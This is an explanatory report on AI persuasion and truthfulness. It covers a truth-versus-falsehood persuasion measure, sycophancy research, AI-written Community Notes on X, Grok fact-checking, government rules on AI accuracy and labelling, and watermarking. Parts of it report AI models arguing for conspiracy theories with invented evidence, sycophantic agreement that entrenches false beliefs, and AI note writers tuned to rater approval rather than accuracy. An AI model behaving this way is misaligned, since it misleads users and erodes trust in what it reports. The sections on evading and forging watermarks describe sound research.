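Asymmetric persuasion is the property of an AI system that persuades people of true claims more readily than of false ones. Finnveden wants developers to build AI with this property, and the conspiracy experiments provide a way to measure it. Let *T* be the average number of points by which an AI system moves people towards the truth when it argues for the truth, and *F* the number of points by which it moves similar people towards a falsehood when it argues for the falsehood. Then:

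*A* = *T* − *F*

A positive *A* means that the truth has an advantage. If the two groups are independent and the 95% confidence intervals for *T* and *F* extend *t* and *f* points on either side, the interval for *A* extends √(*t*² + *f*²) points. Here is the calculation for the models that Costello and colleagues tested:

| Model | *T* | *F* | *A* | 95% interval for *A* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no safeguards | 12.1 | 13.6 | −1.5 | −4.0 to 1.0 |
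| GPT-4o, standard | 12.9 | 11.9 | 1.0 | −1.7 to 3.6 |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | 11.0 | 4.6 | 6.4 | 3.4 to 9.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.1 | 23.2 | −6.1 | −11.5 to −0.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 25.3 | 16.1 | 9.2 | 1.5 to 16.9 |
| Grok 4 | 18.5 | 20.9 | −2.4 | −8.1 to 3.3 |

Like the last three models, GPT-5.2 was allowed to invent evidence, but it usually argued against the theory it was told to promote, and belief in the theory fell by 14 points. Its *F* is therefore −14, and its *A* would be 14 even if it had not changed belief when told to debunk the theory.

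These figures provide no evidence that people are naturally easier to persuade of the truth. The truth had the clearest advantage when a model was told to be accurate or resisted instructions to mislead. Gemini is an exception, since it did better at debunking even though 89% of its claims were false when it promoted a theory. But the intervals for Gemini and Claude are wide, so this evidence is too weak to rank the models reliably.

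The accuracy instruction also helps to explain the trade-off in the political experiments. A general rule against falsehoods removes much of the material for arguing for a false conclusion, but it hardly limits someone arguing for a true one, because they usually have plenty of accurate evidence. The rule can therefore favour the truth without anyone telling the model which conclusions are true.

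One weakness of the measure is that any drift in belief affects it twice. If everyone's belief rose by one point regardless of the conversation, *T* would be one point too low and *F* one point too high, so *A* would be two points too low. That is more than the difference in either of the first two rows. The conspiracy experiments had no control group to detect such drift, because earlier work had found almost no change in people who talked to an AI about something unrelated.

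To calculate *A*, researchers also need to know which side is right. Fact-checking classified 91% of the theories in these experiments as false, so the comparison is reasonable here. But nobody could calculate *A* for a dispute about the right level of immigration. A model might favour the truth about chemtrails and still mislead people about subjects on which experts are unsure.

The value of *A* for one company's model protects only the people who use that model. GPT-5.2's resistance does not stop a propagandist who can train a small open model to be persuasive.

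### From paid surveys to daily use

All these experiments paid people to take part, so the AI had an attentive audience. Most people don't choose to spend nine minutes reading arguments about a policy they dislike. Suppose a campaign persuades 2% of voters to talk to its chatbot, and each moves by 3.9 points, the same as the likely Trump voters in the experiment. The electorate's average preference would then move by less than 0.1 points, and much of that would probably fade before election day. In their studies of political persuasion and of petitions, Hackenburg and colleagues also think that getting people to engage may be the main obstacle.

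Participants in the election experiments also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, which could have made them more resistant than ordinary users or more willing to listen. Labelling a message as AI-written doesn't seem to reduce its effect, but a reputation for political bias does. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* tested the effect of such a reputation in conversations where ChatGPT tried to correct mistaken beliefs about economics. Suspicion of AI can therefore keep people from accepting good arguments as well as bad ones.

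Hundreds of millions of people already talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, as Hackenburg and colleagues note in the study of expert persuaders, and some of those conversations involve politics. A developer who gave such a chatbot a slant could reach far more people than a campaign could.

An AI could also talk to the same person repeatedly. Suppose one conversation a month moves a person 10 points, and 40% of the total shift remains by the next month. After several months, the shift levels off at 10 / (1 − 0.4), or about 17 points, just after each conversation, and falls to about 7 just before the next one. The experiments don't show whether a tenth conversation on the same subject would work as well as the first, since people might get bored or have no further to move.

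The small effect of personalisation may not hold in daily use either. The political experiments gave models a short statement of each person's views and up to nine facts about them. A chatbot with a memory may have a year of a user's questions about work, health and family. This might help it choose better arguments, but increasing the user's trust could matter more. In the conspiracy experiments, people who trusted AI more changed their minds more readily in both directions. Frequent users of AI were harder to persuade, though, so familiarity with AI doesn't always make people more open to persuasion.

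### AI that agrees with its users

A chatbot can also distort beliefs simply by agreeing with whatever the user already thinks. AI researchers call this sycophancy. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) shows mathematically how sycophancy could mislead even a perfectly rational person, if the AI chooses examples that fit the user's theory and the user takes them for a fair sample.

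Suppose a user is trying to guess the rule behind a series of number sequences. The real rule is that the numbers rise, but the user thinks there is a 10% chance that the rule is even numbers rising by two. Suppose also that only one in ten rising sequences fits this narrower rule. If a fair source produced three sequences and all of them fitted the narrower rule, the user should raise its probability from 10% to 99%, because each sequence multiplies the odds by ten.

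A sycophantic AI can leave a user 99% sure of the wrong rule by producing the sequences 2-4-6, 10-12-14 and 20-22-24. All three follow the real rule, so a fact-checker would have nothing to correct. A fair source would almost certainly have included a sequence that proved the user wrong.

In the researchers' experiment with a similar task, people who used an ordinary GPT model became an average of 5.4 points more confident over three rounds. The increase was modest and varied a great deal between individuals, but nobody had told the model to flatter them. A 2025 paper by Rathje, Ye and colleagues, cited in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), found that sycophantic AI makes people's attitudes more extreme and increases their overconfidence.

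The conspiracy experiments provide mixed evidence on whether users prefer an AI that agrees with them. In the first two experiments, people rated the AI that argued for a theory they half believed as more informative and less adversarial than the one that argued against it. But when Costello and colleagues pooled all four experiments, keeping only the conversations in which the AI had followed its instructions, the debunking AI got better ratings overall.

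An ordinary persuasion experiment could miss sycophancy entirely. Suppose half the participants start at 40 and half at 60, and a chatbot that agrees with everyone moves the first group to 35 and the second to 65. The average is 50 before and after, so the measured effect is zero, even though the gap between the groups has grown from 20 points to 30. To detect this, researchers would have to have people with opposing views each discuss the same question with the same chatbot, and check whether their views end up further apart than those of a control group.

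## Community Notes: AI-written corrections rated by people

X, the social network formerly called Twitter, relies mainly on volunteers to correct misleading posts. In its Community Notes programme, some volunteers write short notes with sources and others rate how helpful the notes are. X shows a note under the post only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. A note's writer gains little by flattering one side because every reader sees the same text, whereas a chatbot can tell each user something different.

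In September 2025 X began letting AI programs write notes too. By the following June, a single AI writer run by X's own team produced more than half of the notes X showed, although people still did all the rating. Other companies have copied the programme. Meta replaced professional fact-checkers with a similar one in the United States, and TikTok and YouTube have their own versions.

### How X scores a note

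When the programme began in 2021, a note needed 84% of its ratings to be "helpful". A large group with one political view could meet that standard without anyone else's support. On 28 February 2022 the company replaced the vote with a scoring model, according to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026). Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, explain how it works. It predicts the rating that rater *u* will give note *n*, where 1 means helpful and 0 means unhelpful:

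predicted rating = μ + *i*<sub>u</sub> + *i*<sub>n</sub> + *f*<sub>u</sub> · *f*<sub>n</sub>

Here μ is raters' general tendency to call notes helpful, and *i*<sub>u</sub> is this rater's leniency compared with other raters'. *f*<sub>u</sub> is the rater's viewpoint and *f*<sub>n</sub> is the note's, so their product is positive when the two match and negative when they clash. X uses *i*<sub>n</sub>, the helpfulness that neither leniency nor shared viewpoint explains, as the note's score.

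The model gets no information about anyone's politics. A computer adjusts all the numbers to fit the predictions to the actual ratings as closely as possible, so people who tend to like the same notes end up with similar viewpoints. In practice these viewpoints closely follow the divide between left and right.

In this invented example, μ is 0.4, every rater has average leniency (*i*<sub>u</sub> = 0), and viewpoints are +1 for people on the left and −1 for people on the right. Eight people on the left and two on the right rate both notes.

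| | Left: helpful | Right: helpful | All ratings | Score *i*<sub>n</sub> | Viewpoint *f*<sub>n</sub> |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 8 of 8 | 0 of 2 | 80% | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Note B | 6 of 8 | 2 of 2 | 80% | 0.475 | −0.125 |

For note A, the prediction should be 1 for raters on the left and 0 for raters on the right, so 0.4 + *i*<sub>n</sub> + *f*<sub>n</sub> = 1 and 0.4 + *i*<sub>n</sub> − *f*<sub>n</sub> = 0. Adding the two equations gives *i*<sub>n</sub> = 0.10. For note B, the averages are 0.75 and 1, so *i*<sub>n</sub> = 0.475. A simple vote would score the notes equally, but the model attributes most of A's support to shared politics.

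Wojcik and colleagues set the threshold for showing a note at 0.40. A later paper, *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025), describes the basic rule as showing a note when its score is above 0.4 and its viewpoint is between −0.5 and 0.5. Note B meets both conditions, and note A meets neither.

The real model also pulls every number towards zero, and pulls leniency and helpfulness five times as hard as viewpoint, so it attributes ratings to viewpoint as far as it can before attributing them to a note's helpfulness. The same pull keeps the scores of notes with few ratings closer to zero. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, write the score as the sum of the adjusted ratings, divided by the number of ratings plus a constant. If the constant were 1, a note whose adjusted ratings averaged 0.45 would score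 0.375 after five ratings and 0.44 after fifty, and X would show it only in the second case.

The change of method seems to have improved the notes. In a survey by Wojcik and colleagues, people who saw notes chosen by models of this kind were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading post than people who saw no note. Notes chosen by the old vote reduced agreement by 22%. In a later survey, notes chosen by the model the company adopted reduced it by 26%. In a live test on Twitter, people who saw notes were 25% to 34% less likely to like or repost the posts. Twitter employees ran all these tests.

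### What an AI writer has to do

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed the current system, in which both people and AI write notes but only people rate them. X admitted the first AI writer on 2 September 2025. Raters see a label on AI-written notes.

X's Community Notes team describes its rules for AI writers in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026). A new AI writer first submits practice notes, and software checks the latest 50. At least 95% must have working links, and no more than 2% may look abusive. The software also uses past ratings to predict whether people would say the notes address the post's claims without adding opinions.

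An AI writer that passes gets a daily quota of notes based on its "hit rate", which is the share of its notes that X shows minus the share that raters reject, leaving out notes with too few ratings to judge. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows the maximum of 500. Human writers have no such quota. Their average hit rate is about 1.4%, because raters approve 10.4% of their notes and reject 9.0%.

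AI's share of the notes that X shows has grown quickly. In autumn 2025, Columbia Journalism Review reported that eight AI accounts were writing 5% to 10% of them each day. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, from the R Street Institute, a US think tank, put AI's share at 13.9% for September 2025 to March 2026. In the first three weeks of May it was at least 50.3%, according to Indicator, a news site about online deception. Miller and colleagues say that X was showing 86% more notes a day in September 2026 than a year earlier, so AI has added many notes as well as taking a larger share.

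Most of this comes from the Community Writer, which X's team built with versions of Grok, the company's AI model. In June 2026 it wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those shown. For each post, it predicts whether a note could succeed, looks for sources and writes up to six drafts. Other models then reject drafts that raters probably wouldn't like. Once a note has three ratings, the system may delete it if it seems likely to fail.

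Early deletion saves raters a lot of work. The Community Writer used only 22% of all ratings, so each of its successful notes needed about a quarter as many ratings as other writers' did. But it also lowers the Community Writer's rejection rate, which makes its drafts look better than they are.

### How raters judge AI notes

Two independent studies seem to disagree about whether AI notes succeed more often than human ones:

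| Study | AI notes shown | Human notes shown | AI notes rejected | Human notes rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R Street Institute | 18.0% | 8.9% | 2.3% | 4.1% |
| Li and Bakker | 13.1% | 18.0% | 1.1% | 4.1% |

R Street counted notes on all posts, which probably favors AI. Volunteers can write about anything, including obscure posts that few raters will see, while AI writers choose from posts that users have asked about. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. AI was at a disadvantage in this comparison because X made a post available to it only after enough users had flagged the post. Where a post had both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first. Human notes received a median of 51 ratings and AI notes 22, which would lower the AI notes' scores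 even if people liked them just as much.

To make the comparison fairer, Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes then averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18. When the same person rated one of each, 71% of the comparisons were ties, and the AI note won 54% of the rest. This small advantage came mostly from neutral and left-leaning raters, who scored AI notes about 0.10 higher than human ones on a scale from 0 to 1. Right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher.

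Raters praised the sources of AI notes more often than those of human notes, and they called AI notes argumentative less often. The AI cited Reuters in 7.7% of its notes and posts on X in 4.2%, while human writers cited Reuters in 1.6% and X in 18.7%. Some human writers also drew on AI, citing Grok in 2.6% of human notes. But raters who criticized a note called it incorrect about as often whether AI or a human wrote it, in 24.0% of critical ratings for AI notes and 22.6% for human notes. The AI's lead therefore seems to come more from tone and sourcing than from greater accuracy.

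AI writers are more likely than people to write notes on posts that don't need them. Li and Bakker found that "note not needed" appeared in 37% of critical ratings of AI notes and 26% of those of human notes. R Street describes one AI note that correctly identified where a meme character came from but missed that the post was a joke. R Street estimates that raters spent about 6,900 hours in seven months deciding that AI notes were unnecessary.

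AI has sped up the writing of notes more than the rating of them. When the Community Writer and someone else both wrote about a post, the Community Writer's note came first 60% of the time. But R Street found that, among notes that got a verdict, the median wait was 6.0 hours for those written by AI and 6.3 hours for those written by people, which is not a statistically significant difference. A false post can reach most of its audience in that time.

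Human writers still cover posts that AI doesn't. In June, 30% of the posts with a successful note had no AI note, while 42% had only AI notes. R Street found that volunteers wrote roughly as many notes as before during the first seven months of AI notes, so AI wasn't yet displacing them. Volunteers could start writing fewer notes if they keep finding that AI has already written one.

Notes written by people and AI together have been less successful so far. In February 2026 X launched Collaborative Notes, in which AI drafts a note on request and raters suggest changes. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) found that only 1.8% of these notes earned a helpful rating, compared with 14.1% of AI notes and 9.0% of human ones. The median collaborative note had just five raters across all its versions, so many of these notes had little chance of being rated helpful.

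### Asking Grok

People who don't want to wait for a note can reply to a post with "@grok is this true?" and usually get a public answer within seconds. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand counted about 1.67 million fact-check requests made to Grok and another chatbot, Perplexity, between February and September 2025.

In the same study, *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026), three professional fact-checkers judged 188 posts. Grok agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, almost as often as the fact-checkers agreed with one another (59.3%). This is a weak test of accuracy, because the fact-checkers often disagreed, which leaves the right answer unclear for many posts. The model tested, Grok-3, is also out of date.

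Grok had already made some bad mistakes by then. During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, an AI-generated video of a destroyed airport got more than 6.8 million views, and DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) lists it among the cases Grok got wrong. AFP's report on the study, *Grok shows 'flaws' in fact-checking Israel-Iran war* (Chopra, 2025), says Grok also contradicted itself. Fake videos may still be a weak point for AI fact-checkers. Li and Bakker's writer, which used a newer Grok model for its research, had little or no advantage over people on posts about AI-generated content.

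Wack and Warren studied 47,899 requests to Grok from January and February 2026. Only 3.3% of the posts that people asked about had a visible Community Note. Grok rated 51.4% of the posts true when it gave a clear verdict. In a sample of these verdicts, Perplexity agreed with 84% of the "true" ones and 80% of the "false" ones. This is some evidence that Grok's verdicts were accurate, though two AI systems can share errors.

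Community Notes can't help people who doubt a true post, because X's rules don't allow a note saying that a post is accurate to appear under it. Volunteers wrote 2,981 such notes on the posts in Wack and Warren's study, and ordinary users saw none of them. Users can get this kind of confirmation from Grok.

However, Grok's answers are harder to check. Only 30% named a source or gave a link, and another 60% referred vaguely to reports or searches, while every AI-written note in R Street's data had a link. A successful note also appears to everyone who sees the post. A Grok answer sits among the replies and often reaches few people, which limits both the harm from wrong answers and the benefit from right ones.

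### What the human vote protects against

An AI-written note needs approval from people with different views before X shows it. Raters have to see the drafts, so bad ones aren't entirely private. Columbia Journalism Review describes a mistaken AI note about a video of a "No Kings" protest. Raters never approved it, but screenshots spread and a senator relied on it. Still, X didn't show the false correction to everyone who saw the post, which it might have done if AI had also made the final decision.

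The vote works only if enough people take part. R Street found that 71.5% of AI notes and 79.5% of human notes were still waiting for enough ratings or for agreement across viewpoints. Conference reviewers face a similar problem with AI-written papers, but X's quotas for AI writers discourage weak drafts. R Street calculates that 7,040 AI notes lacked raters, and that about 6,200 of them would have succeeded with more. This estimate is probably too optimistic, because it assumes that the unrated notes are as good as the rated ones and that none of them would divide raters by politics.

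Goyal and colleagues propose giving more influence to raters whose ratings track the estimates of note quality derived from everyone's ratings. X's current model gives every rater equal influence over a note's score after adjusting for viewpoint and leniency. In tests on notes with many ratings, the proposed method matched the current model's accuracy with 26% to 40% fewer ratings. It also made coordinated attacks less effective. Columbia Journalism Review found one such attack, in which a Telegram channel asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a note as unhelpful. The note had already earned a "helpful" rating, and lost it about a day later.

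Even honest and plentiful ratings measure approval rather than truth. In the invented example, the model would give note A the same score whether it was partisan spin or an accurate correction that the right refuses to accept. A false claim that both sides believe could also pass easily. Approval does seem to be a good guide to accuracy on some subjects. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Allen and others, which found that 97% of the notes it examined about COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate. But people wrote those notes, so the result may not carry over to AI systems trained to win approval.

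X trained one of the Community Writer's models on what raters had found helpful, and the system uses predicted approval to filter and delete notes. If raters reward a confident tone or a familiar source more reliably than they notice a subtle error, the AI will learn to write confidently and cite familiar sources. This is somewhat worrying because people in the persuasion experiments could hardly tell when an AI was making things up. It could become a case of epistemic misalignment, since the notes would keep improving by rater approval, the only measure in use. R Street and Li and Bakker both compared AI and human notes mainly by how raters responded, so their results can't rule this out. The notes are public, so anyone could check by hiring fact-checkers to judge a random sample from each AI writer.

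*Fact-checking at a crossroads* (Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts, 2026) reports interviews with 29 fact-checkers, who thought that systems relying on volunteers and AI could support professionals but not replace them. Fact-checkers have an interest in saying so, but R Street's data support their view. AI notes often cite Reuters, Snopes, AFP Fact Check and PolitiFact, so the notes would probably get worse if those organisations did less checking.

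The last risk is concentration, because SpaceXAI, the company behind X and Grok, sets the rules for AI writers and also runs the largest one. X's team says the Community Writer gets the same data as its rivals and has to meet the same quotas, and it has released the program's code for anyone to use. But the competition isn't quite equal, because X forbids developers to train frontier models on its content, while the company trained a version of Grok on Community Notes data.

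Outsiders also had trouble finding out who was writing the notes. In spring 2026, R Street warned that a few unidentified operators could come to control much of what users see. Miller and colleagues disclosed in September that the Community Writer used several accounts, which are listed in the published code. Researchers can use that list to check whether the company's notes favour one side or avoid certain people's posts. Volunteers can still vote down any note they see, but they cannot vote on the threshold, the quotas or which posts X offers to AI writers.

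## Government rules on what AI systems may say and must disclose

Governments make rules about what AI systems tell people. The United States government sets conditions for the language models it buys, and the European Union and China require companies to disclose when content comes from AI. Companies also set their own rules. X decides how AI-written notes reach its users, and OpenAI publishes rules for how its models should behave.

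Rules like these can fail by being too weak to make answers more accurate, or by letting a government impose its own view of what is true.

| Rules | Who has to comply | Main requirement | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Companies selling LLMs to federal agencies | Truthful, politically neutral answers | In force; the budget office's guidance lapses in December 2027 unless renewed |
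| European Union | Companies that supply or use AI systems | Telling people about AI and marking its output | In force since August; the grace period for older systems ended on 2 December |
| China | AI services and online platforms | Visible labels and hidden metadata | In force since September 2025 |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | OpenAI's own models | Honesty and transparency, among five values | Voluntary; revised on 29 October |

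### What the US government will buy

On 23 July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only LLMs that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means a model answers factual questions truthfully and admits uncertainty when the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" means it doesn't slant its answers towards a dogma. Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless users ask for them or can readily see them. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), doesn't cover what companies sell to the public.

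Some of the failures that led to the order were real. One image generator had changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings. But the order's only example of a dogma is "diversity, equity, and inclusion", which it says includes the concepts of systemic racism and unconscious bias. How much either affects people's lives is partly a factual question, which social scientists study and dispute. An official who treats any mention of them as bias has settled that question without looking at the evidence. The Brennan Center (2025), a legal policy institute, argued that the order would promote censorship and make AI less reliable.

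The wording became more even-handed on its way into contracts. In December 2025 the budget director, Russell Vought, issued guidance for agencies that leaves the reference to diversity out of the neutrality principle (Vought, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, 2025). The contract clause in the Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) forbids a model to favour or disfavour any party, ideology or viewpoint by default. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth kept closer to the original wording. In a memo quoted in R Street's *Tech leader*, he wrote that diversity policies and "social ideology" had no place in the department, and ordered it to use benchmarks of "model objectivity" as a main criterion for buying AI.

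### What suppliers have to show

Under Vought's guidance, agencies must ask every supplier for an acceptable use policy, a document such as a model card (a summary of how the developer trained and tested the model), instructions for users, and a way for users to report bad answers. For some uses, agencies can also ask for the model's standing instructions, its content filters and the results of bias tests. They should avoid demanding the model's parameters.

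A supplier could provide all four basic items for a model that is often wrong. Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy makes a related criticism in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (Hickok, 2026). She points out that suppliers evaluate themselves, and that Vought's guidance doesn't repeat an earlier requirement for independent evaluation. Complaints about bad answers also usually go to the supplier, which has an interest in playing them down.

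The Department of Energy goes further. Under its letter, staff should set minimum accuracy levels when they invite bids, and suppliers must recheck their models every year. The letter doesn't yet cover the contracts under which outside organisations run the department's national laboratories.

The department's clause also requires tests for political bias, including "prompt pairs" where feasible. A tester might ask a model to argue for higher taxes and then for lower ones, and compare how often it refuses or adds warnings. Small differences take many requests to detect. If a model refuses 10% of requests to argue for one side and 14% for the other, a tester needs about 1,000 requests per side for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

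Even a thorough test of this kind measures equal treatment, not accuracy. A model that argued equally well that vaccines do and don't cause autism would pass, although vaccines don't cause autism. The Energy clause requires both accuracy and neutrality towards every "viewpoint", but doesn't specify what a supplier should do when a popular viewpoint is false.

### Who decides what is true

The agency that buys a model also decides whether the supplier has complied with the contract. If the Department of Energy "reasonably determines" that a supplier has broken the clause, it can demand corrections, withhold payment and eventually end the contract. The Pentagon issued its own templates on 20 October 2026 (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). They give a supplier 15 business days to respond to a written notice about a suspect answer (MeriTalk, *DOD Sets Contract Requirements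 for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*). Suppliers could dispute such a finding, but a company that depends on federal contracts may find it easier to change the model.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of many agencies, removed most of this language after Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and others objected to its drafts (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). Its final clause, which took effect on 19 October, requires suppliers to make "reasonable efforts" to build models that put accuracy and objectivity first. According to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, the government can still run automated tests for "unsolicited ideological content" and can suspend a model at any time.

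Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said that people could understand "ideological content" very differently. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought an official could still use the clause to pressure a supplier, but that the shorter version left less room to do so (Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*).

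The government's treatment of Grok suggests that enforcement may be selective. Hickok's group and others complained to the budget office that Grok had produced claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa and statements casting doubt on the number of people killed in the Holocaust. As of March 2026, agencies were still expanding their use of Grok, which was available on a Pentagon platform with more than 3 million users. The government had bought it in September 2025 for 42 cents per agency on an 18-month contract. Agencies have to revise older contracts like this one only where practicable, at the latest before extending them.

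One complaint doesn't show how Grok would score on a fair test, and the versions in use may have changed. But an agency trying to enforce the principles consistently would have had good reason to run that test and publish the result. The American rules are exposed to both dangers, since a supplier can meet the basic requirements without showing that its model is accurate, and an official who dislikes a model's politics has several ways to act against it. Lyskawa (2026), in *DOD's New AI Procurement Guidance Could Stifle Competition*, reports similar concerns that officials could apply the Pentagon's broad wording unevenly and discourage smaller companies.

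An independent judge, such as the non-partisan agency Finnveden wants, would reduce the second danger. The US government requires the AI it buys to be truthful and neutral, but has not set up such an agency to check that it is.

### Europe's disclosure rules

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act doesn't require an AI system to be right. It requires companies to tell people where content comes from:

- **Chatbots.** Suppliers must make sure people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious.
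- **Generated content.** Suppliers must mark AI-made text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect, as far as this is technically feasible.
- **Deepfakes.** Anyone who uses AI professionally to make realistic fake images, audio or video must disclose it, with lighter rules for art and satire.
- **Public-interest text.** Publishers must disclose AI-written text about matters of public interest.

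The last duty has a large exception. Agence Europe's *European Commission publishes final voluntary ‘Code of Practice’* explains that the duty covers only material that has had no human review or editorial control. A newspaper can therefore print an AI-written article without a label if an editor has checked it and the paper takes responsibility. This is reasonable because readers can then hold someone to account for mistakes. But an editor who skims an article in thirty seconds may also claim to have reviewed it, and readers can't tell how carefully it was checked.

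These duties began to apply on 2 August 2026. An amending law took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). It gave suppliers of systems already on the market before 2 August until 2 December to mark their content, while suppliers of newer systems had to do so at once (Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026)). Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to FEDIL's *AI Act update*. Content that companies published before the rules applied doesn't need a label.

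On 10 June, the European Commission published a code of practice, written by independent experts, with practical steps for marking and labelling AI-generated content (Munch, *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, 2026). The code is voluntary, but Jones Day's *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* (2026) predicts that companies will use it to show they comply with the law.

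The European approach gives officials little opportunity to impose their opinions, because they can check for a label without deciding whether the content is true. For the same reason, a company can comply with Article 50 and still supply a chatbot that gets most things wrong.

### Labels in China

China's labelling measures took effect on 1 September 2025, together with a mandatory technical standard. AI services must put visible labels on content that could confuse the public, such as a line of text at the start of an article or a notice on a video's opening frame. They must also add a hidden label to the file's metadata that records that AI made the content, identifies the service that produced it, and gives a reference number.

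Chinese platforms must check uploaded files for these metadata labels, which Article 50 doesn't require of platforms in Europe. If the metadata identifies the content as AI-made, the platform tells viewers so. If it doesn't but the uploader declares AI use, the platform labels the content as possibly AI-made. If there is neither a metadata label nor a declaration but the platform detects signs of AI, it labels the content as suspected of being AI-made. Viewers can see from these grades how strong the evidence is, which a single "AI" label wouldn't show.

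If a user asks for a copy without a visible label, an AI service may provide one after explaining the user's duty to label it, but must keep records of the request for at least six months. The measures also forbid maliciously removing or forging labels.

Other Chinese rules impose opinions about the content, which a label of this kind does not. Since August 2023, public chatbots have had to uphold "core socialist values". A 2024 technical document from China's cybersecurity standards committee describes how developers should test this. They prepare at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it shouldn't, many of them about China's political system, history and culture. The model has to refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second.

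The limit on unnecessary refusals stops developers from blocking every sensitive subject. But a model can pass by avoiding facts that the government dislikes. DeepSeek's chatbot declined to say what happened at Tiananmen Square in June 1989 when The Guardian tried it in January 2025. An accurate "AI-generated" label on one of its other answers about Chinese history would not reveal what the model had left out.

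The hidden labels could also help the authorities trace a post they object to, since a reference number and six months of records would be as useful for finding a critic as for finding a fraudster.

### How watermarks and signed metadata work

A watermark is a pattern in the content itself, which software can detect but people usually can't. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, described a simple method for text. Before the model chooses each word, a secret rule based on the previous word divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words. The model then slightly favours green words. A detector that has the rule counts how many words are green. If *T* is the number of words, *g* the number of green ones, and half the vocabulary is green each time, the detector calculates:

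*z* = (*g* − *T*/2) / √(*T*/4)

In a 200-word text by a person, about 100 words should be green. If 130 are green, *z* is 4.2, and fewer than one in 50,000 unmarked texts would have that many. If someone then rewrites the passage and removes half of the excess green words, the expected count falls to 115. About one in 50 unmarked texts has at least that many, so a detector strict enough to protect human writers would miss the rewritten passage.

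Watermarks also work badly for short factual answers, because the model has few words to choose from. For example, the only correct name it can give for the capital of France is Paris. Someone who runs an open model on their own computer can leave out the watermark.

People can also fake watermarks. In *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models*, Jovanović, Staab and Vechev (2024) queried watermarked models and, for less than $50, worked out enough of the hidden rules to imitate the watermarks. An attacker could use this method to make a politician's own statement look AI-written.

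Watermarks can still be useful despite these weaknesses. Google tested its text watermark on nearly 20 million Gemini answers and found no significant difference between users' ratings of answers with and without it, according to Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024) in *Nature*. Many people who post AI text or images don't try to hide it, and a watermark that is easy to apply and identifies their posts would help developers keep unwanted AI text out of training data.

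Content Credentials, the most widely used system for signed metadata, attaches a record to a file showing which camera or program made it and how people edited it. The maker signs this record with a private key. If anyone later changes the file or the record, the signature no longer matches.

The record gives much better provenance than a watermark, but it is easy to lose. A screenshot doesn't contain it, and many platforms delete metadata when users upload files. In October 2025 Kevin Schaul of The Washington Post uploaded an AI-made video with Content Credentials to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video wasn't real, and they had to open the description to see the note. China's duty on platforms addresses this weakness, but Europe's rules don't ensure that the mark a company adds reaches the person who needs to see it.

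A valid signature also proves only that a particular device or program signed the file. In September 2025 Nikon revoked its certificates after a photographer got one of its cameras to sign a picture it hadn't taken. A genuine, signed photograph can still mislead if someone posts it with a false caption.

### Whether labels change belief

Experiments so far suggest that AI labels don't help people much in telling true claims from false ones. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made*, showed headlines to 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. People rated headlines labelled as AI-generated as less accurate and were less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or AI had written them. Labelling a headline "false" had an effect about three times as large.

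Suppose people rate true headlines at 60 out of 100 for accuracy and false ones at 40, and a label lowers both by three points. The gap is still 20 points, so people are no better at telling true headlines from false ones. If nine in ten of the labelled headlines are true, the label makes people's ratings less accurate nine times out of ten.

Labeling longer arguments as AI-written may not make them less persuasive. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, gave 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about policies such as paying college athletes. Some participants saw the message labeled as written by an AI, others saw it labeled as written by a human expert, and the rest saw no label. The messages moved opinions by 9.7 percentage points on average. Almost everyone who saw a label believed it, but the labels did not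 significantly affect how far participants changed their minds or how accurate they thought the message was.

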